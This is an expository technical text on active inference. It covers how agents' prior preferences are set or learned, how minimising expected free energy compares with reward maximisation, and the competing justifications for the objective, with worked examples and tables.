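The precision γ sets how strictly the agent follows its scores. Unlike scaling the log-preferences, raising γ multiplies information and preferences alike. Starting from a gap of 1 nat, multiplying the log-preferences by four lowers the lookout's probability from 60% to 38%, while raising γ from 1 to 4 increases it from 60% to 83%. Champion and colleagues set the two separately in their experiments, with a precision of 1 or 2 for the preferences and 100 for the choice of action.

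The scale of C has no natural value. A modeller who writes "3" for food also sets, even if unintentionally, how much food the animal will give up for a nat of information.

### Flat preferences and missing preferences

If all the entries in a column are equal, C is flat, and each of the n possible outcomes has probability 1/n. The risk is then ln n minus the entropy of the predicted observations, and adding the ambiguity gives

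G(π) = ln n − epistemic value

An agent with a flat C is therefore driven by curiosity alone.

Leaving preferences out altogether can mean something else. In the program by Champion and colleagues, a modeller can, for example, state preferences about an object's position but not its size. The program then copies the predicted distribution for size into C, which they describe as "liking whatever we predict will happen". The risk for size is then zero under every policy, and only the ambiguity remains.

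Three rooms show the difference. The first is well lit, and the animal knows it contains food. The second is just as well lit but has an even chance of containing food. In the third, the animal is equally likely to see food or no food, whether or not the room contains any.

| Room | G with flat C | Chosen | G with missing C | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well lit, contents known | 0.693 | 25% | 0 | 40% |
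| Well lit, contents unknown | 0 | 50% | 0 | 40% |
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 25% | 0.693 | 20% |

With a flat C, the animal favours the only room where it can learn something, whereas with a missing C it avoids the noisy room but has no preference between looking at what it already knows and finding out something new. A modeller who enters a column of zeros to mean "this doesn't matter" will get the flat-C agent, which seeks out observations it cannot predict if it can learn about the hidden state from them.

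### Four ways to specify one goal

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested how the form of C affects behaviour, which they say the literature had largely overlooked. Their agents started in the top-left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom-right corner. Each agent saw exactly which tile it was on, so it did not have to learn A, and its preferences were over tiles. It had to learn B, which describes where each move leads. It also had to infer its own past actions because it had no record of them.

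An episode lasted five time steps, which allows four moves and 4⁴ = 256 plans. Six of these plans reach the goal, each combining two moves down with two moves right. Torresan and colleagues varied C in two ways. The goal was either *hard*, with nearly all the probability on one tile, or *soft*, with the probability spread over the tiles according to their distance from the target. C also either used *goal shaping*, which sets a different target at each time step to mark out a route, or kept the final corner as the target at every step. They ran ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

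| Goal | Goal shaping | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | All ten agents reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft | Yes | Slower to learn, with several episodes below 100% even after episode 17 |
| Soft | No | A sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes |
| Hard | No | A shallower drop around episode 50, then at least 60% in most episodes |

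Over the whole experiment, the unshaped agents were at the goal 15% of the time with soft goals and 14.2% with hard goals. If these are percentages of all time steps, the maximum is 20%, because the corner is four moves away and an episode has five steps. The agents would then have reached the goal in about 75% of episodes with soft goals and 71% with hard goals.

Agents with goal shaping learned less about the grid. They settled on one of the six routes, while agents without shaping made more mistakes but eventually found all six, and their learned B matrix covered more of the true transitions. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents without shaping might cope better if a route were blocked, though the experiment contained no obstacles.

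The drop around episode 50 occurs because an agent can assign lower risk to a plan whose outcome it can't predict than to a correct route it knows well, even if the unknown plan never reaches the goal. For example, a hard C might give 0.992 to the goal tile and 0.001 to each of the other eight. Without goal shaping, the agent predicts that the known route will spend three steps on unwanted tiles and a fourth on the goal, for a total risk of 3 × 6.91 + 0.01, or 20.7 nats. If it has no idea where another plan leads, it spreads its prediction evenly over the nine tiles, and the risk is 3.94 nats per step, or 15.8 nats in all. With goal shaping, the correct route matches the target at every step and its risk falls to about 0.03 nats.

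The unshaped agents still succeeded fairly often because of how they chose their moves. They added up the probabilities of all the plans that began with the same move, rather than following the single most probable plan, and "down" and "right" usually had the highest totals. The rule for scoring plans also included a variational free energy, which penalised plans with very uncertain predictions. When an agent tried an unfamiliar plan, it learned where the plan led, so the risk term itself produced some exploration.

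Torresan and colleagues recommend softer goals to limit the advantage of unknown plans. The evidence for this is weak, because the drop was deeper for the soft-goal agents and their overall lead was less than one percentage point. Soft goals also caused a problem when combined with goal shaping. Moves in this grid have deterministic outcomes, so no plan could reproduce a spread-out preference, and the risks of good and bad plans were close together, between 2 and 4 nats.

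Goal shaping helps much more, but this is the least surprising result, because a modeller who writes a target for every step already knows a route through the maze. In a larger problem, the modeller may not know one.

### Setting C by hand or from a reward

Someone still has to choose the numbers in C. For a living body this can be fairly easy, because physiology gives healthy ranges for temperature or blood sugar. Murray-Smith and colleagues expect it to be harder for people using computers, and they foresee much research on how to elicit and calibrate these preferences.

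In control tasks, modellers often set C to a bell curve centred on the goal position and use it at every time step. This fails in MountainCar, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to get out of a valley. The car must first back away from the goal to build up speed, but this C assigns lower preference to positions farther from the goal.

Modellers can also derive C from a reward signal. Some treat the reward as one more observation and have the agent prefer high values. Torresan and colleagues describe others who make the preferred probability of a state proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the rewards become the log-preferences.

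The scale of the rewards also matters. Suppose a version of FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid of ice with holes in it, gives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for falling into a hole. Used directly as log-preferences, these values favour the goal over a hole by about 28,000 to 1. Dividing all the rewards by ten would reduce the ratio to 2.8 to 1. A pure reward maximiser would play the same way in both cases, but an active inference agent would put more effort into gathering information when the rewards were smaller.

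### Learning C from experience

An agent can also learn its preferences by counting, the same way it learns A. It stores C as Dirichlet counts, starts with equal counts for all outcomes, and adds to an outcome's count each time it observes that outcome. It therefore comes to prefer the outcomes it has observed most often.

In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) tried this in a small FrozenLake with no reward. The agents' preferences depended on what they happened to run into. Some came to seek the frisbee that marks the goal in this game, and others holes.

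In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) scaled the method up with neural networks and called it Pepper. They first trained a world model and froze it, so that any later change in behaviour had to come from the preferences. The agent then played 50 episodes, choosing actions by expected free energy computed with its current preferences. After each episode, it added what it had encountered to the counts. One version learned preferences over hidden states, and another over the reward signal, which told the agent only what type of tile it was on.

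When the map never changed, the agents that learned preferences over states kept to a small patch of the lake and grew more confident in their preference for it. Sajid, Tigas and Friston describe the same pattern in *Active inference, preference learning and adaptive behaviour*. Agents formed confident preferences in a static world, while those in a changing world formed uncertain preferences and explored more. In the Pepper experiments, exploration peaked when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, the agents stopped exploring and headed for whichever of two favourite locations was closer to where they started.

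The agents that learned preferences over tile types mostly came to prefer neutral tiles, because neutral tiles covered most of the map. For example, suppose neutral tiles, holes and goals each start with a count of 1, and in its first 50-step episode an agent lands on 45 neutral tiles, 4 holes and 1 goal. The counts are now 46, 5 and 2, so the agent prefers neutral tiles to goals by 23 to 1, a gap of 3.1 nats. It then uses this preference to choose where to go, which adds more neutral tiles to the count. After 50 such episodes, even an episode spent entirely on goal tiles would shift the preferences by only about two percentage points.

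The clearest case came from a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles and grey walls. Agents of both kinds developed a strong preference for looking at the walls. If an agent started next to a wall, it stayed there.

Sajid and colleagues also tested agents that discarded their old counts every five episodes. These agents replaced old preferences with new ones and kept exploring, even on a fixed map. Discarding the counts addressed drift in this case by leaving the agents with no lasting preferences.

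### Learning C from demonstrations

An agent can avoid counting its own accidents as preferences by learning from an expert. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, recorded what expert players observed and trained a neural network to predict each observation from the one before. The agent uses this prediction as its C. It therefore prefers whatever an expert would probably see next from the agent's current state, and this preference changes as the agent moves. In MountainCar, the agent can prefer rolling backwards at the bottom of the valley and driving forwards later.

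The agent then scores each step by the log-preference of the new observation plus an epistemic term, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses the score as its reward. The method needs only the experts' observations, not their actions. The experts were agents that others had already trained by reinforcement learning, and 5,000 pairs of successive observations were enough to train the preference network.

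Shin and colleagues tested the method on MountainCar, on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and on Acrobot, where it swings up a jointed arm. They averaged the results over 50 runs. Agents with a hand-written preference for the goal learned little in MountainCar and learned CartPole more slowly than agents with a learned preference. Acrobot had no obvious goal position, so the researchers did not compare the two preferences there.

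The learned preference also beat maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older way of recovering a reward from behaviour, on both MountainCar and CartPole. It did about as well as behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, on MountainCar and worse on CartPole. The epistemic term made no significant difference, and without it the agents learned CartPole faster at first. So the experiments support learning preferences from experts more than expected free energy as a whole. Shin and colleagues add that training was unstable and the tasks were simple.

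A C learned in this way also inherits the expert's habits, because the network learns what experts usually see, whether or not they were aiming for it. It also has little information about situations that no expert encountered. Working out what another agent wants is harder than predicting what it will see.

### Fixed or learned?

If the modeller fixes C for one maze, the agent will keep heading for the same corner after the food has moved. If the agent instead updates C from its own experience, its preferences drift towards whatever it observes most often, such as neutral tiles and grey walls.

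The drift follows from identifying an agent's preferences with the states it tends to return to after a disturbance, as Da Costa and colleagues do. This is plausible for animals, because evolution has removed most of those whose usual states were bad for them. A newly built agent has no such history, and its usual states are just the ones it has happened to be in.

*Irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it odd that active inference encodes preferences as prior beliefs and then never updates them, even though people are often unsure what they want and change their minds. A commenter replied that only the deepest preferences, such as those about body temperature, need to be fixed. In an agent with several layers, the higher layers could update quickly and the deeper ones slowly, and the slower a layer updates, the more its predictions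 behave like preferences.

Another option is to define preferences over whole histories. A fixed preference for eating and then drinking will make an agent want food at one moment and water at the next. Under both proposals, the agent's wants can change, but they depend on something fixed that somebody still has to choose. Sajid and colleagues accept this for practical uses. They advise against using Pepper where people need to control what the agent does, as in a self-driving car, and say that precise preferences would have to be established there under supervision.

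## How does minimising expected free energy differ from maximising reward?

A reinforcement learning agent picks the actions that should bring it the most reward. Economists describe choice in much the same way. Each outcome has a *utility*, and a rational agent maximises the average utility, weighted by probability. An active inference agent needs no explicit reward function, as *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out, but C does much the same job. If ln C(o) is the utility of outcome o, the split of G into pragmatic and epistemic value becomes

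G(π) = −(expected utility) − (expected information gain)

Modellers who derive C from a reward R use the same translation in the other direction. With a scale factor β, they set

C(s) = exp(β R(s)) / Σ exp(β R(s′))

so that ln C equals βR plus a constant that affects no choice. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, interpret β as the strength of the agent's motivation to reach rewarding states. As in the FrozenLake example, this scale affects the choices of an active inference agent but not those of a pure reward maximiser.

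Active inference adds what looks like a bonus for learning to reward maximisation, but this bonus changes the agent's choices even when nothing is hidden from the agent.

### A certain meal or a likely one

A hungry animal's C gives 0.9 to food and 0.1 to nothing. The animal can have a meal for certain, or enter a lottery that gives it the same meal 90% of the time and otherwise nothing. It sees exactly what it gets, so there is no ambiguity and G equals the risk:

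G = KL[Q ‖ C] = −E[ln C] − H[Q]

| | Certain meal | 90% chance of a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ln C | −0.105 | −0.325 |
| Entropy of the outcome | 0 | 0.325 |
| Risk | 0.105 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected ln C takes the certain meal. The active inference agent prefers the lottery, although with γ = 1 it picks the lottery only 53% of the time.

The animal chooses the lottery because its outcomes occur in exactly the proportions given in C. A utility maximiser would treat 0.9 and 0.1 as a strong preference for food and want food every time. An agent that minimises risk treats the same numbers as target frequencies, with no food one time in ten. The entropy of 0.325 nats also counts as information gain, since the animal will find out whether it gets food, although it created that uncertainty by entering the lottery.

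No utility function over "food" and "nothing" can produce this preference, because the expected utility of a lottery can never exceed the utility of its best prize. Getting food for certain has a risk of 0.105 and getting nothing for certain has a risk of 2.303, while the mixture of the two has a risk of zero.

The two agents can disagree only when some actions have uncertain outcomes. If every action led to one known result, all the entropies would be zero and both agents would rank the actions by ln C.

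### Sharpening the preferences

A modeller can bring the two agents closer together by concentrating C on food.

| Food preferred to nothing by | Risk of the certain meal | Risk of the 90% chance | Chances of a meal that beat certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 0.105 | 0 | Above 74% |
| 24 to 1 | 0.041 | 0.034 | Above 89% |
| 99 to 1 | 0.010 | 0.144 | Above 97% |
| 999 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.367 | Above 99.7% |

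The 90% lottery loses its advantage over a guaranteed meal once the agent's prior preferences favour a meal over no meal by about 26 to 1. However sharp those preferences become, the agent still ranks some lotteries above the guaranteed meal, but only ones that almost always provide a meal.

The same reasoning holds for any fully observed choice. With C built from a reward, minimising G means maximising

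E[R] + H[Q] / β

With n possible outcomes, the entropy is at most ln n, so the option with the lowest G falls short of the best available expected reward by at most (ln n)/β. This bound shrinks to zero as β grows.

### When the two agents choose alike

Da Costa and colleagues proved theorems about planning in this limit. Their standard is *Bellman optimality*, which means choosing, in every state and at every time, an action that maximises the total reward expected from then on. Backward induction finds these actions by working out the best last action for every state the agent might be in, then the best second-to-last action given that the last one will be chosen this way, and so on back to the present.

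The theorems cover problems with finitely many states, actions and time steps, in which the agent knows the rewards and the effects of its actions. For these problems, in the limit as β goes to infinity, a sequence of actions that minimises G also maximises expected reward. If several sequences do so, minimising G selects the one with the highest entropy of future states, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping options open.

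An agent usually has to choose a first action without committing to a whole sequence of actions. The standard scheme adds up exp(−G) over all the sequences that start with a given action and picks the action with the highest total. Da Costa and colleagues proved that this scheme is Bellman optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but not for longer plans.

Suppose an animal can walk either to a fork or to a bush. Fruit is equally likely to be on the left or the right of the fork, and the animal will see which when it gets there. At the bush it has a 60% chance of food. The plan "fork, then left" yields a meal half the time, and so does "fork, then right". If the animal has very sharp preferences and compares fixed sequences of actions, it therefore goes to the bush, even though walking to the fork and looking before choosing a side would get it a meal every time.

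A recursive scheme called *sophisticated inference* corrects this. It scores an action by its immediate risk plus the expected free energy of the agent's next action in each state it might reach. The fork then counts as a guaranteed meal. In the same limit of β, this scheme coincides with backward induction and is Bellman optimal for any finite number of steps.

The results extend to hidden states if the agent's inference is exact. The tie-break then favours sequences with high entropy of future states and low ambiguity. Published versions of sophisticated inference generally use approximate inference, so how close their agents come to optimal depends on the quality of the approximation.

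The theorems hold in a limit where information and entropy no longer compete with reward, so they show that a modeller can turn an active inference agent into a reward maximiser. But with an ordinary C, such as nine to one, the animal still prefers the lottery.

### KL control, control as inference and information bonuses

Several older methods also combine reward with entropy or information. KL control, which leaves out ambiguity, agrees with active inference about the two meals.

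*Control as inference* uses Bayes' rule to choose actions. The modeller adds an artificial observation, "this step succeeded", whose probability grows exponentially with the reward, and infers which actions the agent probably took given that observation. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) attributes the difference between this method and active inference to where each puts the goal. Control as inference conditions on success and keeps its model of the world accurate, while active inference builds the goal into the model as a prior, which biases the model towards predicting what the agent wants. As a result, the control as inference objective has a penalty on the divergence between states where active inference has an information gain, and it has an extra term for the entropy of observations given states.

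The difference may be smaller than this suggests. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from optimal control with partial observations and derives a formulation equivalent to active inference.

Da Costa and colleagues say, loosely, that control as inference minimises risk but not ambiguity. That describes KL control well but some popular algorithms less well. Soft actor-critic, for instance, adds the entropy of the agent's own choice of actions to the reward. It adds no bonus for a lottery run by the environment, so an agent using it would have no reason to prefer the lottery when offered the two meals.

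*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) sorts these methods more generally into *divergence* and *evidence* objectives. Divergence objectives, such as risk, favour high entropy in future observations, which is the source of their information gain. Evidence objectives favour observations that are probable under the preferences, which pushes the entropy down. Most reinforcement learning objectives derive from evidence objectives and therefore don't produce information-seeking exploration. In the meal example, the two kinds of objective differ by exactly the 0.325 nats of entropy.

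Reinforcement learning researchers often add the missing exploration by hand, so that the agent maximises

reward + w × information gain

If the reward is ln C, an agent offered the two meals switches to the lottery when w, the weight on information gain, exceeds 0.68. Active inference sets w to 1. Da Costa and colleagues call information bonuses ad hoc because somebody has to add them to the reward, whereas information gain follows from the definition of G. But somebody also has to choose the scale of ln C, which has the same effect as choosing w. Multiplying the reward by β and keeping w at 1 ranks policies in the same way as leaving the reward alone and setting w to 1/β.

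### What information is worth to a reward maximiser

A reward maximiser that plans well seeks information without a bonus for doing so. In the earlier example, an animal can see from a lookout which of two valleys holds fruit. If it has time to search only one valley, it finds the fruit half the time without looking and every time after looking, so the view is worth half a meal. If a landslide blocks one valley, the animal will search the other whatever it sees, so the view is worth nothing to a reward maximiser. G includes the same 0.69-nat credit for the lookout in both cases.

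Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, relates these two valuations by comparing three agents. The Bayes-optimal agent maximises reward and takes into account what it will learn from later observations. A naive agent also maximises reward, but plans as though it would never observe anything again, even though it updates its beliefs after each step. The standard active inference agent plans in the same way as the naive one, but adds the expected information gain to its reward. On this account, this epistemic term partly compensates for the agent's failure to plan for future observations.

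Wei's main theorem sets upper limits on how much reward the naive agent and the active inference agent lose compared with the Bayes-optimal agent. Both limits contain a term proportional to the expected information gain. For the naive agent, the coefficient of this term is d h² times the largest possible reward, where d is the discount factor per step and h = 1/(1 − d) is the effective planning horizon. The active inference agent's information bonus reduces the coefficient by h. If the largest reward is 1, the coefficient falls from 90 to 80 when d is 0.9, and from 9,900 to 9,800 when d is 0.99. Over long horizons, the bonus therefore removes only a small part of the possible loss.

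The theorem is also weaker than its summary, that G approximates the Bayes-optimal policy. A lower upper limit on the loss doesn't guarantee a lower loss. The theorem assumes that, by one measure of error, the active inference agent does no worse than the naive agent, which is close to what one would like to prove. It also assumes that every action yields at least 2 nats of information. There must be at least eight possible states for an observation to yield that much, so the theorem doesn't cover the valleys or any other problem with two hidden states. Wei describes these assumptions as conservative, and notes that in many environments the uncertainty disappears within a few steps, after which all three agents behave almost alike.

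A further assumption is that the preferences in C are strong enough for the reward an agent gains from a new observation to outweigh the information it can no longer collect. This is necessary because minimising G favours resolving uncertainty, and a well-informed agent has little left to resolve. Better information never lowers the reward an ordinary reward maximiser can expect, but it can make the future look worse under G, so an agent with weak preferences may get distracted by things it could learn. Raising β reduces the problem, but how high it has to be depends on the environment.

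Planning in sophisticated inference already accounts for later observations. The lookout's value therefore includes the benefit of choosing the better valley, and the 0.69 nats are added to that. For this reason, Wei does not regard the bonus as a correction in this scheme, and warns that the agent may gather too much information at the expense of its task. This is compatible with the optimality theorem of Da Costa and colleagues, because the bonus vanishes relative to reward in the limit they consider.

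### Is active inference a separate theory of choice?

The strongest claim that minimising expected free energy (G) is distinct from maximising reward is that expected utility is only one part of G. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, derive G from assumptions about physical systems and recover older theories by dropping terms. Pragmatic value alone gives expected utility, and epistemic value alone gives Bayesian experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing informative experiments. They add that one could in theory rewrite any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets their assumptions as an active inference algorithm. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, argues for the same unification on engineering grounds, but offers no benchmark comparisons. Robots normally need separate methods for perception, learning,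 planning and control, and active inference would put them all under a single objective.

Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, objects that these comparisons use too simple a version of expected utility. One of them involves a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1 in one arm, a loss of 1 in the other, and a cue that shows which is which. The agent has two moves and cannot leave an arm once it has entered. Advocates of active inference had reported that an expected utility agent would place no value on visiting the cue. But an expected utility agent that compares whole plans would value it, because checking the cue first is worth 1, while guessing is worth 0 on average.

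In another version, the agent can leave the wrong arm and correct its mistake. Guessing immediately yields a total reward of 2 or 0, while checking the cue first always yields 1, so the averages are equal. An agent that adds up rewards is indifferent. But economists normally apply a utility function to the reward, and a concave one makes the agent averse to gambles. If utility is the square root of the total reward, guessing has an expected utility of 0.71 and checking has a utility of 1.

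Kuhn then describes a paraglider who can try for a 1 km mountain with a 60% chance of reaching the top, or a 1.5 km mountain with a 40% chance. Failure means ending up in a chasm. With log-preferences equal to height, both options have an expected value of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.673 nats, so an active inference agent is indifferent between them. The economist's agent, if its utility is the square root of height, picks the lower mountain, which has an expected utility of 0.60, compared with 0.49 for the higher one.

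This last example is less damaging than it looks, because the active inference agent also picks the lower mountain if the modeller writes the square roots into C. Kuhn acknowledges this possibility but doubts that such personal utility functions fit the physical philosophy behind active inference, though in practice the modeller chooses C.

Kuhn also connects the two theories. Suppose an expected utility agent has a limited ability to deliberate and is penalised, in nats, for moving its predictions away from where they started. If we treat the solution to this problem as a preference distribution, and assume that the distribution doesn't depend on the action, the agent minimises the divergence from it. Active inference does exactly this in a fully observed world. With hidden states, the bounded agent's score equals G without the ambiguity term.

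Much of the dispute is about what may count as a reward. If utilities attach only to outcomes, active inference differs from reward maximisation, because no such utilities can make an agent prefer a 90% chance of a meal to a certain one. If rewards may also depend on the agent's beliefs, G is one reward function among many. Wei points to an existing family of partially observed problems that define rewards this way, for tasks such as exploring an area. Being able to rewrite other algorithms as active inference does not settle the dispute either, because the rewriting also works in reverse. As Wei notes, a classical theorem in statistics implies that, for any reward function and any choices, some prior beliefs make those choices optimal.

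Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that active inference contains expected utility maximisation as a special case, if one treats log-probabilities as utilities and ignores the value of information. Ngo sees an advantage in how active inference treats goals. Expected utility theory separates beliefs from goals, but people represent both with the same concepts, and both change when those concepts change. In active inference, a goal is a belief so rigid that changing the world is easier than revising the belief.

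Ngo objects that active inference doesn't explain how conflicting goals inside one agent interact strategically, whereas expected utility theory has game theory and bargaining theory for conflicts between agents. The usual approach in active inference is to average the goals, giving more weight to the more confident ones. For example, one part of an animal might predict that it will feed and another that it will hide. If the parts can learn, each gains influence by overstating its confidence, which distorts the average. Ngo suggests replacing the average with procedures that give the parts less reason to exaggerate, such as prediction markets for beliefs, auctions for plans and votes for values. Ngo calls the proposal vague and tentative, and admits to being confused about how minimising expected free energy works. The objection applies most clearly to agents made of parts that learn separately.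 In the agents described so far, a modeller writes all the preferences into C, and no part of the agent can bargain over them.

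## Why should an agent minimise expected free energy at all?

Variational free energy is worth minimising because it is an upper bound on surprise, and because lowering it by changing a belief brings that belief closer to the exact posterior. Expected free energy, G, needs a separate justification, since averaging variational free energy over future observations does not give G. Advocates of active inference have often presented G as variational free energy carried forward in time, but researchers have since proposed several other reasons for minimising it.

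### Averaging over future observations

Champion and colleagues describe how expected free energy, G, came to be defined in their paper on message passing. G was first defined as the variational free energy of a policy. Since future observations are not yet available, the definition was then changed to average over the observations the agent predicts. The difficulty is choosing which belief about the hidden state to use in that average.

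Once the agent has seen an observation o, it will update its belief to Q(s | o, π). If it averages the free energy it will have at that point, it gets

FEF(π) = E[ln Q(s | o, π) − ln P(o, s)]

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley call this the *free energy of the future* and argue that it is the natural extension of variational free energy. G uses the belief the agent holds before the observation:

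G(π) = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln P(o, s)]

Subtracting the second from the first leaves E[ln Q(s | o, π) − ln Q(s | π)], which is the expected information gain. So

G(π) = FEF(π) − expected information gain

On this account, G favours information because its definition subtracts the information gain.

The change also affects what G bounds. The free energy of the future is at least −E[ln C(o)], the expected surprise of the outcomes measured under the preferences C instead of the model's predictions. With exact inference, G equals this expected surprise minus the information gain, so it is a lower bound, and reducing it does not guarantee that expected surprise falls. In the two-room example, the clear room has a lower G than the murky one (0.311 nats against 0.789) but a higher expected surprise (0.984 against 0.874).

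If inference is only approximate, G can be an upper bound on expected surprise, provided the approximation error exceeds the information gain. Millidge and colleagues think this will be rare, because good inference reduces the error while the agent seeks out information gain. They also consider the defence that exploring early may help later, because once an agent has learned all it can, the information gain is zero and G equals the expected surprise. They accept this as a heuristic, but note that it is the usual argument for adding a curiosity bonus to any objective.

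### Does the natural extension discourage exploration?

Millidge and colleagues go further and say that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration. They write the target P(o, s) as P(o | s) Q(s | π), with a likelihood biased towards preferred observations, which gives

FEF(π) = −E[ln P(o | s)] + expected information gain

The information gain now counts as a cost, like complexity in variational free energy.

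Whether the agent avoids information depends on the target. The target for the two rooms was C(o) Q(s | o, π), which gives the biased likelihood an information gain that exactly cancels the penalty. With exact inference, only the expected surprise remains, as the paper's appendix shows, so the agent is indifferent to information. The penalty remains if the target is C(o) Q(s | π), which means that the agent prefers to see food whatever the state.

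| Score | Clear room | Murky room | Chance of choosing the clear room |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.311 | 0.789 | 62% |
| FEF with target C(o) Q(s \| o, π) | 0.984 | 0.874 | 47% |
| FEF with target C(o) Q(s \| π) | 1.657 | 0.959 | 33% |

"Discourages" is therefore too strong for the usual target, but neither version makes the agent curious.

There is also no easy way to repair the derivation. If we repeat the standard proof of the bound with the prior belief Q(s | π) in place of the posterior, the expression inside the average matches G, but the average treats observations and states as independent. To recover G, we have to assume either that they are independent or that the observation doesn't change the agent's belief. Under either assumption the agent learns nothing, so the epistemic value is zero. Millidge and colleagues found the second assumption in an earlier published proof.

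### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge and colleagues propose starting somewhere else. An agent should act so that what it predicts comes as close as possible to what it wants. This gives the *free energy of the expected future*:

FEEF(π) = KL[Q(o, s | π) ‖ P(o, s)]

The agent keeps an accurate model for its predictions and a separate, biased one for its preferences. This avoids the puzzle of how an agent with a single biased model could forecast anything reliably.

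This objective contains the same information gain as G. Millidge and colleagues therefore expect the same epistemic behaviour and suggest it as a fairly straightforward replacement. But the rest of the formula differs. The predicted joint distribution is Q(o | π) Q(s | o, π), so with the target C(o) Q(s | o, π) the second factor cancels and

FEEF(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] = G(π) − ambiguity

This is just the risk over outcomes, which slightly favours the murky room. Millidge and colleagues describe the missing ambiguity as an additional exploratory term that draws the agent towards uncertain observations, but the term can also draw it towards noise. Suppose C is flat and the agent can enter either a well-lit room with unknown contents or a room where a coin toss determines what it sees. Both rooms score zero, although the agent can learn something only in the first.

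The new objective has one theoretical advantage over G. Once an observation has arrived, there is nothing left to average over, and the objective becomes ordinary variational free energy, assuming the agent does not wish the present were different. An agent could therefore use one objective for both perceiving and planning, and Millidge and colleagues suggest that the free energy principle might require this one. However, the free energy of the future also reduces to variational free energy in this case, so the property is not unique to their proposal.

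### The argument by contradiction

The older defence of G, from Friston, Parr and colleagues, is an argument by contradiction. An agent has prior beliefs about which policies it will pursue. By the free energy principle, everything about the agent changes to minimise free energy, including whatever determines its policies. If the agent did not expect to minimise free energy in the future, it would choose policies that fail to do so, which contradicts the premise that it minimises free energy. The only consistent prior is therefore one that favours policies with low expected free energy.

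Millidge and colleagues reply that this argument assumes we already know what the free energy of a future observation is. An agent that expects to minimise the free energy of the future is just as consistent, and it prefers the murky room. The argument gives no reason to choose one formula over the other.

An agent can minimise something without expecting to minimise it. A thrown ball follows a path of least action without any beliefs about its path. Something similar could be true of a simple organism. The premise would then hold, but it would not imply that the organism has a prior over policies.

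### A derivation from physics

In the physical approach, Friston and colleagues describe the world as a set of states whose rate of change is a regular flow plus random fluctuations. This determines how probable each path through the states is. The most probable path is the one where the fluctuations are zero, their most likely value. Things that persist keep returning to a characteristic set of states, and the long-run probabilities of those states play the role of preferences.

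Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) derives expected free energy (G) in this setting as an upper bound on the surprise of a system's future *autonomous* states, meaning its internal states and the states through which it acts. In the formula, the complexity term of variational free energy becomes risk and the inaccuracy term becomes ambiguity. This is consistent with the lower bound above because that bound concerns a different quantity, the surprise of future observations under the preferences.

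Later work by Friston and colleagues identified conditions under which the different versions of G agree. As Champion and colleagues summarise it, the main condition is that random fluctuations are vanishingly small and the system senses its surroundings with almost no uncertainty. In a discrete model, this means each state always produces its own observation. Ambiguity is then zero, and risk over states equals risk over outcomes.

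Only the clear room meets this condition, so the derivation does not cover a choice between it and the murky room. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity term is redundant for the systems they describe. They keep it in applications so that an agent will seek out unambiguous situations and come to behave like those systems.

That is a reason to give ambiguity some weight, but not to give it a weight of exactly one. Consider the score

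risk + w × ambiguity

When there is no ambiguity, the score is the same for every w. In the example, the agent favours the clear room if w is above 0.15 and the murky room if it is below, and the fluctuation-free case does not determine which is right.

The preferences raise a similar problem. In the physical account, they are the long-run probabilities of a system that has settled into its characteristic states. Champion and colleagues point out that an active inference agent has not always settled, so the states it prefers may differ from those its model predicts.

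### Is the free energy principle too general?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023) that the principle is too general to predict behaviour. He argues that if it holds for both bacteria and people, it cannot explain much about why the human brain works as it does.

Defenders of the principle concede much of this. Friston and colleagues call it "(almost) tautological". They expect it, like the principle of least action, to yield predictions only once someone has specified a model of a particular animal or machine.

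This reply works for the principle, but it weakens the case for G. Suppose one animal always picks the clear room, another always picks the murky one, and both survive. A researcher could describe either animal as minimising free energy by choosing a suitable model and preferences. A principle that fits both animals cannot show that an agent must weigh information against food as G does. Any evidence for that would have to come from experiments where the researcher fixes the model and preferences in advance.

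Millidge and colleagues leave open which objective the free energy principle requires, if any. They see this as an opportunity for researchers to try other objectives within active inference.

### Which formula needs justifying?

The literature also disagrees about which formula is the definition of G and which ones follow from it. Champion and colleagues tried to settle this by looking for a single root definition from which one could derive the four formulations in use:

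- risk over outcomes plus ambiguity
- information gain and pragmatic value
- risk over states plus ambiguity
- entropy and expected energy, which is −H[Q(s | π)] − E[ln P(o, s)], where P(o, s) is the target

The last formulation favours policies that leave many states possible, as long as those states are preferred and unambiguous. The first two formulations are the splits derived earlier, which are equal to each other. Champion and colleagues show that the last two are also equal to each other, so both are upper bounds on the first two. This assumes the target uses the same likelihood A as the agent's model.

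They then tested two candidates for the root:

| Root definition | Outcome risk + ambiguity | Information gain and pragmatic value | State risk + ambiguity | Entropy and expected energy | Published justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over outcomes plus ambiguity | Yes | Yes | As an upper bound | As an upper bound | None found |
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

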